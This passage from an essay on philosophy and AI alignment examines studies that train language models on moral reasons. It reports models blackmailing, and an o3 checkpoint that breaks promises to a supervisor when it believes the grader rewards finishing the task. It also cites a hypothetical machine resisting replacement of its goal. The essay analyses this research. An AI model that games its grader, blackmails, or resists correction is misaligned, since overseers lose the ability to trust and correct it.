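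Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the principles behind good behaviour can be more effective than only showing it good behaviour. Their results support this, but they count a fairly broad range of things as reasoning. In one sample response, the AI declines to falsify records partly because, it says, it opposes deception and must work within established rules. These reasons describe the AI's character more than they argue for refusing.

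In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution together with fiction about AIs that behave well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. So the model may improve mainly because it learns what sort of character it is supposed to be, with the reasons serving as signs of that character. Researchers could test this by training two copies on identical good conduct, giving one copy sound reasons and the other bad reasons stated just as earnestly. If both improved equally, the improvement would not depend on whether the reasons were sound.

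It is also unclear how well such training carries over to new situations. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on temptations like those in the test, it improved on the test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models. The model trained on advice improved on both the test and an audit. Even so, models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, as if they had learned facts about a character they did not fully identify with.

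Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, gave a more pessimistic general assessment seven months later, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen and colleagues got better results when they had AI agents search for ways to train ten kinds of failure out of a model. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But these tests looked for the same failures that the training had targeted, so they required less generalisation than going from giving good advice to refusing to blackmail Kyle. Training on reasons can evidently generalise far in some cases, but developers can't yet rely on it.

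### Behaving well because it is rewarded

A model could pass all these tests for the wrong reason. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader rewards honesty, a model that values honesty and a model that wants high scores will both be honest. The second model is like Foot's trader, who is honest because it pays.

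Kant thought that no example could rule out a hidden motive of this kind, but he could not give two copies of the same agent opposite beliefs and compare how they acted. Højmark and colleagues did this with a language model, varying what each copy believed the grader rewarded and checking whether it stayed honest. They instilled the beliefs by training each copy on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while the leaders of OpenAI, the company that made the model, preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

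Højmark and colleagues ran this test on two saved versions of OpenAI's model o3, from early and late in a course of reinforcement learning that did not include safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version did so 40 and 24 per cent of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 other tests, which involved coding, the model also became more inclined to side with the grader during training, while its preferences between other parties changed comparatively little.

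The late version treated "keep your promises" as a hypothetical imperative, with the grader's approval as the end. This is not a selfish end in the ordinary sense. Højmark and colleagues leave open whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Either way, its honesty depends on a belief about what the grader will approve of, and that belief could be false or could stop mattering when no grader is present.

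These findings don't show that the models Kutasov and colleagues trained were only pleasing a grader. In most of their experiments, the model learned by imitating written examples, so it had less opportunity to learn what a grader rewards. The improvement also lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat for reward in a setting that encouraged it. The obvious next experiment is to train a model on moral reasons with their methods, then give two copies of it opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. If both copies kept their promises, that would be much better evidence that the model had acquired honesty as an end.

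### Instilling a value and persuading someone who lacks it

Even if training of this kind succeeded completely, it would not be persuasion. To persuade the indifferent thief, a speaker has to give him a reason that he can assess by standards he already has and is free to reject. Training adjusts the model until it is more likely to produce text like the examples, whether or not the model finds them convincing.

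The same method can also teach falsehoods. Kutasov and colleagues taught a model about the constitution by training it on AI-written documents. Højmark and colleagues used such documents to teach a model the false claim that OpenAI's leaders insist on a particular way of writing loops in computer code. Successful training is therefore not evidence that what the model learned is true or right. Harman's murder syndicate could presumably use the method to train a model in its own code of conduct.

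The difference from how people acquire values is smaller than this may suggest. Parents do not argue toddlers into caring about other children, and McDowell thought a good upbringing could let someone see reasons he could never have reached by deliberating. Sonnet 4 could already give good advice about dilemmas before training stopped it from blackmailing people. Its training may have worked partly by extending something already present to situations where it previously had little effect, much as a reminder might work on a person who cares about others but has not been thinking about them.

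The factory machine has no such concern to extend. Its makers could give it one by replacing its goal, though Bostrom's reasoning suggests that it would resist if it understood the plan, since it would produce less with a different goal. The owner of the steel has no access to the machine's workings, but he can talk to it, offer it a trade, or build a better fence.
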